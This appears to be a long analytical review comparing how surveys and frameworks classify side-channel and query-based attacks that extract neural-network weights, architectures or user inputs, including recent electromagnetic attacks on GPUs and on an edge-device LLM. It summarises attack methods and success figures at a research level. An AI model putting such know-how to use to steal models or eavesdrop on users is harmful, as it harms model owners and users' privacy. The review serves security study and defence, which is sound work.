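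Neither example quite fits the rest of the taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues describe model extraction as an attack carried out by submitting queries. They list six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive system may have, including query access and control of the training data, but none involves observing the hardware. A security team that started with this list would find model extraction under query access and might assume that monitoring the API was enough.

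They also report that Jagielski and colleagues showed that exact extraction is impossible and that extracting functionally equivalent models is computationally prohibitive. These limits apply only to query-based attacks, a restriction they don't mention.

The sections on data reconstruction and membership inference do not mention side channels. The edition dates from March 2025, so it could not include the 2026 study that inferred membership from a device's power consumption. NIST intends to update the taxonomy as new attacks appear.

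None of the 16 tactic definitions in ATLAS mentions side channels, power or electromagnetic emissions. The "AI Model Access" tactic includes access to "the physical environment where data is collected", but that phrase refers to what a model's sensors observe, such as the road in front of a camera. Under the same definition, reaching a model may require access to the system that houses it, which could include a device in an attacker's hands. Tactics are broad aims, so ATLAS could still have a narrower technique for physical leakage.

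An attack that relies on measuring a chip's emissions is hard to classify under either of the two exfiltration techniques. The attacker does not obtain the weights from the API's answers, even if the attack also involves sending inputs, and does not copy a file over a network, as in a conventional data theft.

RAND gives hardware leakage its own entry, "Side-channel attacks (including through leaked emanations; i.e., TEMPEST attacks)", using the name of an old government programme for attacks that read such emissions. The entry is in the category "Nontrivial Access to Data or Networks", alongside eavesdropping and ways into computers that have no internet connection. Model extraction is in a different category, "AI-Specific Attack Vectors". An electromagnetic attack that recovers weights could fit either category, but RAND classifies it by the signal it reads, as a side-channel attack. The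 side-channel entry covers power and radio emissions, sound, light, shared caches and the analysis of deliberate faults.

The separate placement reflects a different view of what attackers use side channels for. Academic surveys mostly discuss attackers who work out a network's design or weights from its leakage. RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to leak all of a frontier model's weights this way, because the model has so many weights and side channels carry little information. An attacker might instead use a side channel to obtain a key that decrypts the weights or gives access to them.

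A side channel that leaked one bit per second would reveal a 256-bit key in just over four minutes, but a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years. (RAND puts the storage that frontier models need in the terabytes.) A small network with 1,000 eight-bit weights would take a little over two hours. Real channels may be much faster or slower, but the ratios help explain how researchers can recover weights from a microcontroller while security planners for a data centre worry more about keys.

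Most of the examples in RAND's entry concern keys, passwords and espionage. The entry describes side-channel attacks on AI models as "still nascent", but warns that processors designed for AI are more vulnerable because they are relatively new.

### Which attackers could do it

RAND also estimates who could carry out each attack, which neither of the other schemes does in the same way. It defines five attacker levels, called operational capacity categories, from amateurs (OC1) to the most important operations of the most capable states (OC5). RAND scores each attack from 1 to 5 for each level. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%.

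| Attack vector | OC1: amateurs | OC2: professional opportunists | OC3: crime syndicates or insiders | OC4: standard state operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

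An OC4 operation has resources comparable to 100 experienced people working for a year with up to 10 million dollars. For OC5, the figures are 1,000 people, several years and up to 1 billion dollars. Both levels also include help from a state, such as legal cover. Model extraction and side channels have identical scores, and only OC4 and OC5 attackers score above 1. Even amateurs have a reasonable chance with social engineering, which means manipulating staff into giving access.

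RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several other steps remain, so obtaining a decryption key could qualify. The last score for side channels therefore doesn't mean a 40–60% chance of stealing a model from its emissions. The score assumes that the victim is an average technology company with only commonly available security, and it accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to accept the cost and risk.

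The two attacks have equal scores, but the uncertainty about them differs. Experts' views on model extraction ranged from "very easy to obviously infeasible", and RAND marks it as an attack whose nature could change very rapidly. RAND does not mark side channels this way, but they were among the attacks on which experts disagreed most. Each score is a rough centre of the experts' views, not a rate calculated from past attacks.

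The scores also have little relevance to small devices, because RAND assumes a very large model that customers reach online. RAND also does not cover the protection of a model's architecture, partly because an architecture is a small amount of information that many employees need to know. Side-channel researchers have recovered architectures more often than anything else about a model, so much of the academic evidence falls outside RAND's scope.

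For planning, RAND matches the five levels of attacker with five security levels. Measures against an attack normally start at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. By that rule, measures against side channels and model extraction start at Security Level 4. The experts' other advice also shaped the final requirements.

### Later work on the RAND framework

RAND revised the 2024 report once, in June of that year, to correct formatting, add acknowledgements and make one addition to the appendix on attacks. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. Someone may reveal these secrets in a short conversation, so the people who know them matter as much as the machines. Their report is a companion to the 2024 list and identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories.

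In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a separate group (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) began to turn RAND's highest security level into a standard for data centres. The first version focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware.

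## Where the classifications disagree

Some of the surveys' disagreements are only about names, and others are about which attacks count as side channels. Both kinds make the surveys harder to combine, because the same study can fall into different categories in different surveys. The most confusing name is "software attack", which has two meanings.

### Two meanings of "software attack"

In the first meaning of "software attack", the attacker sends inputs through the model's ordinary interface and studies the answers. In the second, the attacker uses a side channel that a program can read, such as the activity of a shared cache, to learn from how the machine computes the answers.

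Horváth and colleagues use both meanings in one paper. Their introduction contrasts physical attacks with "software-level attacks", such as membership inference, attribute inference and copying a model by querying it. Near the end, they discuss timing that an attacker measures in software, and "software based memory access pattern attacks". They sometimes use a clearer name for query attacks, "algorithm-based model stealing". Zhao and colleagues use only the second meaning in their taxonomy, which separates software side channels from query-based attacks.

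Confusing the two meanings can reverse a conclusion. When Oliynyk and colleagues concluded that software access reveals no more than a model's architecture, they were writing about caches and timing. A reader who has the first meaning in mind would think they meant that queries cannot reveal parameters, which is false. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used about three million queries to recover the parameters of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had about 100,000 parameters and the attack took less than an hour. On every possible input, the copy's output was within 2<sup>−25</sup> (about 0.00000003) of the original's. The attacker had to know the architecture already and be able to send any input and see the model's full numerical output. The researchers excluded timing and other side channels, so the attack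 relied only on queries and the model's outputs.

### One attack under three names

The same paper mislabels another attack. Carlini and colleagues write that it is possible to steal a model "with just a cache side-channel", without query access. The work they cite, *CSI NN* by Batina and colleagues, describes an electromagnetic attack and has "electromagnetic side channel" in its full title, so the label is a slip and not a different definition. The earlier taxonomy, which Carlini and Jagielski also worked on, lists the same attack as a "power side channel".

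The cache label for *CSI NN* is the most misleading, because it changes what the attacker seems to need. A cache attack requires a program on a shared processor, while Batina and colleagues needed instruments beside the chip. The label also makes *CSI NN* look like a counterexample to the usual finding that caches reveal a network's structure but rarely its weights. Carlini and colleagues add that their own attack is 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) times more precise. Their results compare it with two earlier query-based attacks but include no figures for *CSI NN*, so readers cannot check the claim for *CSI NN*.

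### Timing

Horváth and colleagues classify side channels by the property that the attacker measures. They count timing, power and electromagnetic emission as physical, and memory access patterns as "logical". Zhao and colleagues put timing under software. Both choices are defensible, since time is a physical quantity but a program can measure it without instruments.

Surveys disagree on how to classify the attack in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, a 2018 paper by Duddu and colleagues. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the attacker needed only the model's API and an accurate clock. The attacker inferred the number of layers from response times, then used the model's answers to reconstruct its parameters. Xie and colleagues give this attack its own category, "remote timing", while Zhao and colleagues call it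 a software side channel. Horváth and colleagues define timing as physical because of the type of signal, but they list this study under "Non-physical SCA" (side-channel analysis) because the attacker measures the time in software.

The attack does not quite fit Zhao and colleagues' definition either. They describe side-channel attacks as exploiting leakage from a model's physical implementation "rather than directly querying the model interface", but an attacker who times a model's answers does query the interface.

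Attacks that everyone calls physical can also use timing. Horváth and colleagues explain that an attacker can use a recording of a chip's power or emissions to tell some activation functions apart by how long they take. Two other common functions take about the same time, so the attacker has to distinguish them by differences in power. Since one recording contains both kinds of evidence, it would make little sense to call part of its analysis a timing attack.

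The surveys also classify cache attacks differently. Xie and colleagues explain that the attacker times access to a memory address to work out whether its contents are in the shared cache. The attacker measures time to learn about memory access, and Horváth and colleagues accordingly file cache attacks under memory access patterns. Xie and colleagues give caches a separate category. If every attack that measured time were classified as physical, *Cache Telepathy* would be physical too, although its attacker only ran a program on a shared machine.

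### Memory traffic

Zhao and colleagues place memory access patterns in two categories, software side channels and invasive hardware attacks. They do not sort the studies they cite by whether the attacker runs a program or handles the device, which would make the division useful.

The surveys disagree on how to classify a 2018 attack by Hua and colleagues on a chip designed to run neural networks securely. According to Xie and colleagues, the attacker observed the chip's traffic with its external memory and inferred the network's structure and parameters, even though the chip encrypted its data. They say the attacker exploited a pattern in the traffic without interfering with anything, and they put the study in a category for memory access patterns, where it is the only entry. Zhao and colleagues call the attack invasive, a class they describe as direct interference with the hardware's operation.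 Horváth and colleagues count it as non-physical.

DeepSniffer, a 2020 attack that recovered the architecture of networks running on a graphics processor, is even harder to classify. Xie and colleagues report that the attacker learned how much the processor read from and wrote to memory, either from electromagnetic emissions or by "bus snooping", which means monitoring the wires that carry data between parts of a computer. Both methods usually require someone to be at the device, so Xie and colleagues list it under physical access. Zhao and colleagues list it under software, next to an attack that works through a shared cache.

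Horváth and colleagues list DeepSniffer twice. It is the first entry in their table of physical attacks, where they record that the attacker needed no specific knowledge of the network or its inputs. It appears again in their discussion of non-physical attacks, among studies that read information directly from a bus. A closely related 2019 paper by the same team is also in the bus-reading group, and in the memory-access group as well. (The memory-access group even includes ProxylessNAS, which is a method for designing networks and not an attack, so nobody should count studies from these lists without checking them.)

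Memory traffic is listed twice because an attacker can obtain it in two ways. Inferring it from emissions involves measuring a physical quantity, but reading it from a bus gives the information directly, so Horváth and colleagues classify bus reading as non-physical. That term is unhelpful for a device owner, because an attacker has to get at least as close to the device to probe a bus as to record emissions.

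### Fault injection

Horváth and colleagues, like Méndez Real and Salvador, cover only passive attacks and so leave out fault injection. Zhao and colleagues include it among hardware side channels, and Oliynyk and colleagues, Mohammadi and colleagues, and RAND also include it under that heading to some extent.

Surveys have a practical reason to include fault attacks alongside passive side channels. Both kinds of attacker target the machine instead of the API, often with similar access, and can obtain the same secrets. Zhao and colleagues cite SNIFF, an attack that uses faults to recover information about a model, and say it works particularly well on models adapted from existing ones. A reader who wants a complete list of hardware threats would not find SNIFF in a survey limited to passive attacks.

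The case against counting deliberately caused errors as side channels is that they fit the term poorly. Zhao and colleagues introduce side channels as "unintended information leakage", but an attacker causes these errors on purpose. The attacker must also be able to change the machine's behaviour, unlike in attacks that only measure it. Excluding attacks that cause errors gives the clearer definition, as long as the survey tells readers where to find them.

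DeepSteal, the Rowhammer attack by Rakin and colleagues that the NIST taxonomy cites, also blurs this boundary, because it causes errors without physical access to the machine. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, list it as fault injection. They report that the attacker recovered some of the weights' bits, inferred the rest, and copied networks as complex as ResNet-34, but that the method is limited to platforms that hold the model in ordinary computer memory, such as cloud services.

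Zhao and colleagues list DeepSteal as an invasive attack on memory access and write that such approaches "require physical access". This is wrong, because DeepSteal uses Rowhammer, which a program can carry out on a shared machine. Their category assumes that the attacker both interferes with the hardware and can touch it, but only the first is true of Rowhammer.

Horváth and colleagues classify some attacks on parameters as passive even though the attacker must choose the inputs carefully. They note that this assumes a stronger attacker than one who merely knows the inputs. In their usage, a passive attacker does not tamper with the hardware but may decide what it computes. A reader who assumed that a passive attacker waits for other people to use the model would underestimate what these attacks require.

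### Power that software can read

An attacker who reads power use through monitors built into a computer or a shared chip gets a physical signal without bringing an instrument near the device. Surveys that divide attacks into physical and software ones have no obvious category for this attack.

Horváth and colleagues classify DeepTheft, a 2024 attack that used power measurements to identify a network's architecture, as non-physical, along with several attacks on FPGAs that the attacker can reach remotely. Coqueret and colleagues describe the recordings used in DeepTheft as "physical traces". The two descriptions are compatible because Horváth and colleagues use "physical" to describe the attacker's access, while Coqueret and colleagues use it to describe the signal.

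Horváth and colleagues list *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*, a 2022 paper by Dubey and colleagues, as non-physical. Zhao and colleagues put it beside *CSI NN*, in the category they associate with attackers close to the device. The attack is an exception in that category because, as the paper's title indicates, it uses remote power monitors. Anyone who relied on the category would wrongly think that a locked server room was enough to prevent it.

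Horváth and colleagues mention DeepTheft a second time, as a memory-access attack that could recover parameters once an attacker knows the architecture. This is probably a citation error, since DeepTheft's title describes stealing architectures through a power side channel.

Sanjaya and colleagues avoid most of these problems by giving the probing interface a separate axis, but their remote interface leaves one ambiguity. It includes channels that convert changes in power into something else an attacker can observe, such as timing differences. An attack can therefore belong in a survey of power side channels even if the attacker never sees a power reading. The same attack would be a timing attack in a survey that sorted by what the attacker measured. GATEBLEED, in which delays caused by a power-saving feature revealed membership, is close to the boundary between the two categories.

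### Queries and leakage together

Several attacks use both the model's predictions and leakage from the machine running it. Two of the eight side-channel studies that Xie and colleagues list do this: the timing attack by Duddu and colleagues, and DeepEM, the 2020 attack by Yu and colleagues.

According to Xie and colleagues, the attacker in DeepEM inferred the architecture from electromagnetic emissions, timing and power, then used the model's predictions to reconstruct the parameters. A survey can accurately describe DeepEM as a side-channel attack on the architecture followed by a query-based attack on the parameters.

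The attack by Coqueret and colleagues is harder to split because it needs both electromagnetic leakage and queries. Earlier query-based methods that needed only the model's final label had worked on fully connected networks, in which every neuron in a layer receives all of the previous layer's outputs, but most image-recognition networks also have other kinds of layer. Coqueret and colleagues used the leakage to divide a network into simpler parts, and applied the mathematics of query-based extraction to each part. They assumed that the attacker had physical access to the device and knew the architecture, but had none of the training data.

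They tested the method on a microcontroller. Their copy of a shortened MobileNetv1 had a fidelity of 88.4%, and their copy of a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters had 93.2%. Inputs designed to fool the copies also fooled the originals in 95.8% and 96.7% of cases, respectively. The MobileNetv1 copy was therefore still very useful for reconnaissance, even though it disagreed with the original on more than one input in ten. The result also weakens Horváth and colleagues' judgement that attackers could not recover a usable MobileNet. It does not overturn that judgement, because this MobileNet was shortened and the two teams used different measures.

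Coqueret and colleagues compare earlier attacks under three types: cryptanalytic (the attacker calculates the weights from the model's answers), side-channel and fault injection. They label their own attack "cryptanalytic and side-channel". Oliynyk and colleagues' rule would make it a side-channel attack, because any use of leakage from the machine is enough. That rule gives every hybrid a single category, but it puts this attack in the same category as *CSI NN* and doesn't show how much the attack relied on queries.

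Xie and colleagues give a definition that makes the choice unnecessary. Write f for the original model, O(f) for everything the attacker observes, and A for the method that turns those observations into a copy. The attacker wants

d( f, A(O(f)) )

to be small, where d measures how much the two models differ. O(f) may contain labels, confidence values, response times or emissions. For a hybrid attack it simply contains two of them, such as a label and a recording of the emissions made while the chip computed it.

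The definition covers every attack in this section, but only by ignoring how the attacker came to observe O(f), which is what most readers of a classification want to know. Xie and colleagues have to add that information in a table. Their related definition of a private model also appears to have an inequality the wrong way round. They call a model private against an attack if

Pr[ d( f, A(O(f)) ) < ε ] > 1 − δ

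When ε and δ are small, this means the attack almost always produces a close copy. For a private model, the difference should almost always be at least ε.

### Seven studies in three surveys

The table below describes seven of these studies by what the attacker observed, what access the attack required, what it revealed and whether the attacker disturbed the hardware. The last three columns show how each survey classifies them.

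| Study | Observed | Access | Revealed | Hardware disturbed? | Horváth and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CSI NN* (2019) | Electromagnetic emission, timing | Instruments near the device | Architecture, parameters | No | Physical | Hardware | Physical access |
| Duddu and colleagues (2018) | Response time, answers | API | Architecture, parameters | No | Non-physical | Software | Remote timing |
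| Hua and colleagues (2018) | Memory traffic | Connection between chip and memory | Architecture, parameters | No | Non-physical | Hardware, invasive | Memory access pattern |
| DeepSniffer (2020) | Memory traffic, through emissions or a bus | At the device | Architecture | No | Physical and non-physical | Software | Physical access |
| DeepEM (2020) | Electromagnetic emission, timing, power, answers | Instruments near the device, API | Architecture, parameters | No | Physical | Hardware | Physical access |
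| Dubey and colleagues (2022) | Power | Remote power monitor | Parameters | No | Non-physical | Hardware | Not listed |
| DeepSteal (2022) | Contents of memory | Program on the same machine | Parameters | Yes | Not listed | Hardware, invasive | Not listed |

The surveys agree in substance about three of the seven. They all treat *CSI NN* and DeepEM as attacks near the device, and none of them treats the timing attack by Duddu and colleagues that way. They disagree about Hua and colleagues, DeepSniffer, and Dubey and colleagues. In each of these cases, the attacker observed something in the hardware but did not clearly fit the usual picture of a person recording a chip's emissions. DeepSteal appears in only one of the three surveys, so there is no other classification to compare.

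### Which rule works best

If a survey had to sort the seven studies by only one of the table's descriptive columns, a good rule should put few of them in two categories.

Sorting by what the attacker observed puts four studies in more than one category. *CSI NN* and DeepEM each used several signals, Duddu and colleagues combined response times with the model's answers, and DeepSniffer could go under emissions or memory traffic. Engineers can use this rule to see which kinds of leakage matter, but it leaves out the attacker's position, so the remote power monitor in Dubey and colleagues' attack would share a category with a probe on a circuit board.

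Classifying attacks by what they revealed also puts four studies in two categories each, because attackers who obtain a model's parameters have often worked out its architecture first. This classification lets a model's owner see immediately which secrets are at risk. But it does not distinguish attacks by how they obtained the information, so the timing attack through an API falls into the same two categories as *CSI NN*.

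Classifying the seven studies by whether the attacker disturbed the hardware puts each in a single category, but separates only DeepSteal from the rest. Counting double entries is not enough to judge a classification, since a survey that put everything in one category would have none. Zhao and colleagues' division into software and hardware also lists none of the seven twice, but it separates DeepSniffer from Hua and colleagues, although both attacks observed memory traffic.

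Classifying attacks by the access they require works best. With three categories (the API alone, a program or circuit on the same machine, and instruments at the device), only DeepEM needs two. If the survey classifies each attack by the most demanding access it requires, DeepEM and the hybrid attack by Coqueret and colleagues each fit in a single category. Only the attack by Hua and colleagues is uncertain, because its category depends on how the attacker observed the memory traffic.

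This rule also has drawbacks. It puts the timing attack by Duddu and colleagues in the same category as the query attack by Carlini and colleagues because both needed only an API, so it no longer separates side channels from queries. It groups DeepSteal, which disturbed the memory, with *Cache Telepathy*, which only observed a cache. It also doesn't distinguish *CSI NN*, which recovered weights, from DeepSniffer, which did not.

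Recording access and signal separately resolves most of these disagreements. Méndez Real and Salvador do this for power attacks, as do Sanjaya and colleagues. Under this scheme, Dubey and colleagues' attack is a power attack with remote access, which is consistent with both labels it has received. The timing attack by Duddu and colleagues has the same access as ordinary queries but a different signal. A hybrid attack still needs more than one entry under signal, because it uses both the model's answers and the leakage.

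## How much attention power and electromagnetic attacks get, and whether it is too little

The number of power and electromagnetic attacks in a survey depends partly on whether you count remote power readings, such as those of Dubey and colleagues. The table below includes any study that measured either signal, with or without instruments at the device. Its figures are only roughly comparable because some surveys list attacks and others list everything they cite.

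| Survey | Works it covers | Power or electromagnetic studies |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 9 earlier attack papers | 1 |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | More than 100 papers on attacks and defences | Some of the 14 studies with hardware access |
| Rigaki and Garcia | 53 attack papers | Outside its scope |
| Horváth and colleagues | 27 attack papers | 26 |
| Sanjaya and colleagues | 15 attacks on machine learning | 15, of which 5 used instruments |
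| Mohammadi and colleagues | About 30 to 40 papers | 2 described in detail |
| Zhao and colleagues | 275 references | At least 7 |

The figure for Horváth and colleagues leaves out one of their 27 papers, which its title describes as a timing attack.

### Seven works out of 275

Zhao and colleagues discuss power and electromagnetic attacks mainly in one paragraph of about 80 words, in a main text of about 43 pages. The paragraph cites two works on power, by Dubey and colleagues and by Xiang and colleagues, and three on electromagnetic emission: *CSI NN*, DeepEM and a 2019 paper by Yoshida and colleagues. A section on edge devices adds a sixth work, a 2024 power attack by Liu and Wang. The reference list also includes a seventh, Li and Merkel's comparison of substitute models trained with and without power information.

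Seven is a minimum, because a few other titles in the list mention side channels without naming the signal. The citations also contain errors. *CSI NN* appears in the list twice, the section on edge devices cites the fault attack SNIFF as an example of power analysis, and a section on defences presents Liu and Wang's attack as a way to detect model theft.

The subsection on training a substitute model cites 33 works, while the whole side-channel section cites only 15 on particular attacks. These five make up a third of those 15, so power and electromagnetic attacks get no less attention than other side channels. The imbalance in this survey is mostly between query-based attacks and side channels of every kind.

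The survey by Zhao and colleagues recommends five measures for judging an attack's success, including fidelity and the similarity of the stolen parameters to the originals. Its efficiency measure compares the copy's accuracy with the number of queries. None of the five covers how many recordings an attacker needs, how long they take to collect or how close the attacker has to be, so a reader could not use them to compare two power attacks properly.

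The 27 papers in the table by Horváth and colleagues can be used to check how much a general survey leaves out. Four recover only the user's input, which a survey of model extraction has no particular reason to cover. Of the 23 that recover some part of the model, Zhao and colleagues cite four: *CSI NN*, DeepEM, DeepSniffer and the paper by Xiang and colleagues.

Scope explains part of this difference. Zhao and colleagues cover every kind of extraction, along with defences, cloud services and joint training, and no survey that broad can cite everything. Dates don't explain it, because Horváth and colleagues published in August 2024 and Zhao and colleagues cite several papers from 2025. Zhao and colleagues also didn't simply choose the fullest studies. The 2019 paper by Yoshida and colleagues is one page long, and largely the same group published a five-page paper on a similar attack the following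 year.

Neither survey covers the whole literature on power attacks. Horváth and colleagues cite ten works in which the attacker measured power through internal monitors or similar channels, but leave them out of their table. The count of 27 therefore omits the kind of power attack that Sanjaya and colleagues consider most common.

### Which chips, networks and secrets

The same 27 papers show where there has been little research. The table below groups them by the hardware that ran the network and counts how many recovered each kind of secret. Some recovered two kinds.

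| Hardware | Papers | Architecture | Parameters | User's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGAs | 13 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Processors and microcontrollers | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Graphics processors | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 16 | 11 | 5 |

If Méndez Real and Salvador are right about the disputed attack by Maji and colleagues, it belongs in the second row instead of the first.

Nearly half the papers concern FPGAs, while fewer than a quarter concern graphics processors, the usual hardware for large models. Only one paper recovered parameters from a graphics processor, and none recovered a user's input from one. Part of the reason is technical. Horváth and colleagues explain that graphics processors and FPGAs perform many operations at once, so an attacker often can't pick out and count a network's layers in a recording, as they could with a simple processor. None of the papers covers a custom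 AI processor such as Google's TPU, although several of the FPGA papers attacked accelerator designs that also specialise in neural networks.

The range of networks studied is narrower still. Eleven papers studied only convolutional networks, the usual kind for image recognition, nine studied only fully connected networks, and five studied only single-bit networks. The other two each covered two of these three types. Horváth and colleagues called for work on transformers and diffusion models, which none of the papers studied. They warned that existing methods might not transfer easily, because attackers usually practise on known layer types, and a company can keep the details of a new one secret.

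The list shows little sign that interest was growing quickly, with seven papers from 2020, six from 2021, four from 2022 and five from 2023. According to Horváth and colleagues, only one of the papers discussed using the stolen information as a step towards another attack, which was finding inputs that fool the original model. No paper in the table tried to recover training data, and power-based membership inference came later.

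### What researchers have attacked since

BarraCUDA, whose attack needed millions of recordings, is the only paper in the table that recovered weights from a graphics processor. It first appeared in 2023 and then at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. The attack targeted a convolutional network on a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots and cameras, and it applied only to the chip's general-purpose cores. Large models mostly rely on Tensor Cores, specialised units for multiplying matrices.

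*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores. Its first author, Péter Horváth, was also the first author of BarraCUDA and the 2024 SoK. The first target was a two-layer convolutional network on a newer NVIDIA computer of the same kind. The attacker held a probe over the chip, could choose the network's inputs and knew how the software carried out the calculations. The attack recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. *Kraken* gives both 300,000 and 100,000 as the average number of recordings needed per weight, and about 10,000 was enough in the best example. Even 300,000 is a clear improvement on BarraCUDA.

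The experiment did not include recovering the second layer, so it does not resolve the main doubt raised in the SoK, that errors in one layer spoil the recovery of the next. But it does weaken the objection that physical attacks work only on simple or outdated hardware.

The second part of *Kraken* is more striking but showed much less. The researchers targeted Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, running on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card. They placed an antenna up to one metre away, in some tests with a sheet of glass in between. From the emissions, they could tell how many tokens the model generated, and they could detect that the emissions varied with its inputs and individual weights.

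The researchers tested whether this was enough to recover a weight by assuming that the attacker already knew the first seven weights in a group of eight and had to find the last, which had 5,106 possible values. They ran the test on three parts of the model, using two million recordings made from a metre away through glass. The correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. These results are far better than chance, but the attack identified only one weight outright, and the model has about a billion.

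Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues call the long-distance attack a proof of concept and write that "exploiting it is not yet practical". They add that extracting every layer of a network remains difficult even from close up, largely because of the computation required. The attack on the small network also required freely chosen numerical inputs, which an attacker can't give a language model because it converts each word into a fixed list of numbers.

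Their term "far field" can also mislead readers, because it refers to a region defined by how electromagnetic waves behave, which need not be far away. By the formula they use, it starts about one centimetre from the chip, though they caution that other parts of the card may be emitting the signal.

They argue that an attacker may not need a billion weights. Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the changes in two small tables of numbers instead of rewriting the large ones. A table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns contains about 4.2 million weights. A LoRA change of rank 8 would use two tables, of 2,048 × 8 and 8 × 2,048, or 32,768 numbers. That is still more than a hundred times the 288 weights that the researchers recovered, and a model has many such tables. They did not extract a LoRA adaptation.

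*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack that targets the conversation instead of the model. The researchers ran the Llama model of the same size, in a version trained to follow instructions, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. The attacker places a probe near the processor and records its electromagnetic emissions, with no access to the device's software or network traffic, but must first have trained a recognition system on a similar device.

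The researchers chose 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", and tried to tell which one the model was writing. They succeeded 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. In a second attack, they considered all 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary and identified the same kind of words, which the attack had also been trained on, with 94.3% accuracy.

Results were much weaker for words that the attacker had not practised on. The correct token was among the first 100 guesses in 67% of cases, and its median position was 54th out of 128,256. This narrows the options greatly, but not enough to read a sentence directly. Ten words with 54 candidates each would give about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> combinations, although grammar and context would rule out nearly all of them.

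A third attack reconstructed the meaning of users' prompts, but not necessarily their wording. It works because, just before the model outputs a word, its internal state still contains information about what the user asked.

The tests were easier than eavesdropping on an ordinary conversation. In the main dataset, every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one of the 50 words, so the sensitive word always came second. The training and test recordings came from the same collection. A signal from the computer marked the relevant calculation in each recording. Alhalawani and colleagues don't assume that a real attacker would have this signal, so an attacker would have to find the calculation some other way. They also collected a smaller set of recordings with 17 different prompts, to check that the attack did not depend on one wording.

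Work since 2024 has started to fill two of the gaps, transformers and weights on graphics processors. It has also added the text a model generates to the SoK's three kinds of secret. But the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Lejla Batina of Radboud University is an author of *CSI NN*, the 2024 SoK, BarraCUDA, *Kraken* and the October 2026 study. This doesn't make the results doubtful, but independent groups have yet to reproduce the newest ones.

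### The case that device makers are missing out

General surveys matter because many readers won't look any further. Zhao and colleagues say they wrote theirs for engineers, policymakers and lawyers as well as researchers. An engineer choosing a chip for an offline medical assistant, for example, would learn from the survey that power and electromagnetic attacks exist and usually require someone near the device, but not how many recordings they take, which current chips researchers have tested or how much of a network they have recovered. Without this information, the engineer could easily overestimate the danger or dismiss it.

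One short paragraph on power and electromagnetic attacks is also too little if the danger is as great as the survey suggests. Zhao and colleagues describe healthcare models as "particularly vulnerable to side-channel attacks" and say that edge devices are at risk of physical capture. Their evidence for the healthcare claim is *CSI NN*, which attacked small networks on microcontrollers and did not test a medical device. If the danger is smaller than they suggest, they should qualify the warning.

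The need for physical access is also not always much of an obstacle. An attacker who wants the model inside a consumer device can buy one and measure it at leisure. If the manufacturer has put the same model in every unit, extracting it from one exposes them all. Learning what a particular patient asks a medical assistant is harder, because the attacker must get near that patient's device while it is in use. Surveys that mention physical access only briefly rarely distinguish these two situations.

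The move towards running language models on small devices strengthens the case that these attacks get too little attention. Alhalawani and colleagues point out that people often choose local models to keep their conversations private. A local model removes the risk that someone will intercept the conversation on its way to a server, but not the risk from a probe beside the processor.

### The case that the balance is about right

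An attacker who uses an API needs only a customer account, can work from another country and can automate the whole process. There is also evidence that this happens on a large scale. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using "industrial-scale" distillation to imitate American models.

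How much such copying achieves is disputed. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Governments and companies are already arguing over query-based copying of commercial models, but there has been no comparable dispute over copying through power or electromagnetic emissions.

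Some older examples of query-based theft are weaker. Zhao and colleagues cite a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates as a "striking real-world example", which they say shows how criminals can combine extracted models with biometric data. But cloning a voice does not require copying a model, and their reference is a case study of cybercrime in Lusaka. It would be unfair to demand a documented theft for physical attacks while accepting an example like this for queries.

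Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Horváth and colleagues report a confirmed theft of a model through its power use or electromagnetic emissions. The physical attacks they discuss are research demonstrations, as are those in *Kraken* and the October 2026 study. Such attacks are also hard to carry out in practice. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues note that getting a probe close to the chip in a powerful graphics card means removing its cooling, which may damage the card or make it shut down. Present evidence suggests that an attacker who succeeded would still have only part of a model.

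Even someone who has the device may find other routes easier. If the manufacturer has stored the model in an unencrypted file, a thief can copy the file instead of reconstructing the model from emissions. Physical side channels matter most when the owner has blocked such routes, for example by encrypting the model. A general survey could reasonably give more space to the attacks most owners are likely to face first.

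However, a lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that physical attacks are rare than it would be for query-based attacks. A company can search its API's query records for suspicious patterns, but a passive probe leaves no such record, and someone who buys a device and measures it at home may never contact the model owner's systems. Investigators could find a copied model and still not know how the thief got it.

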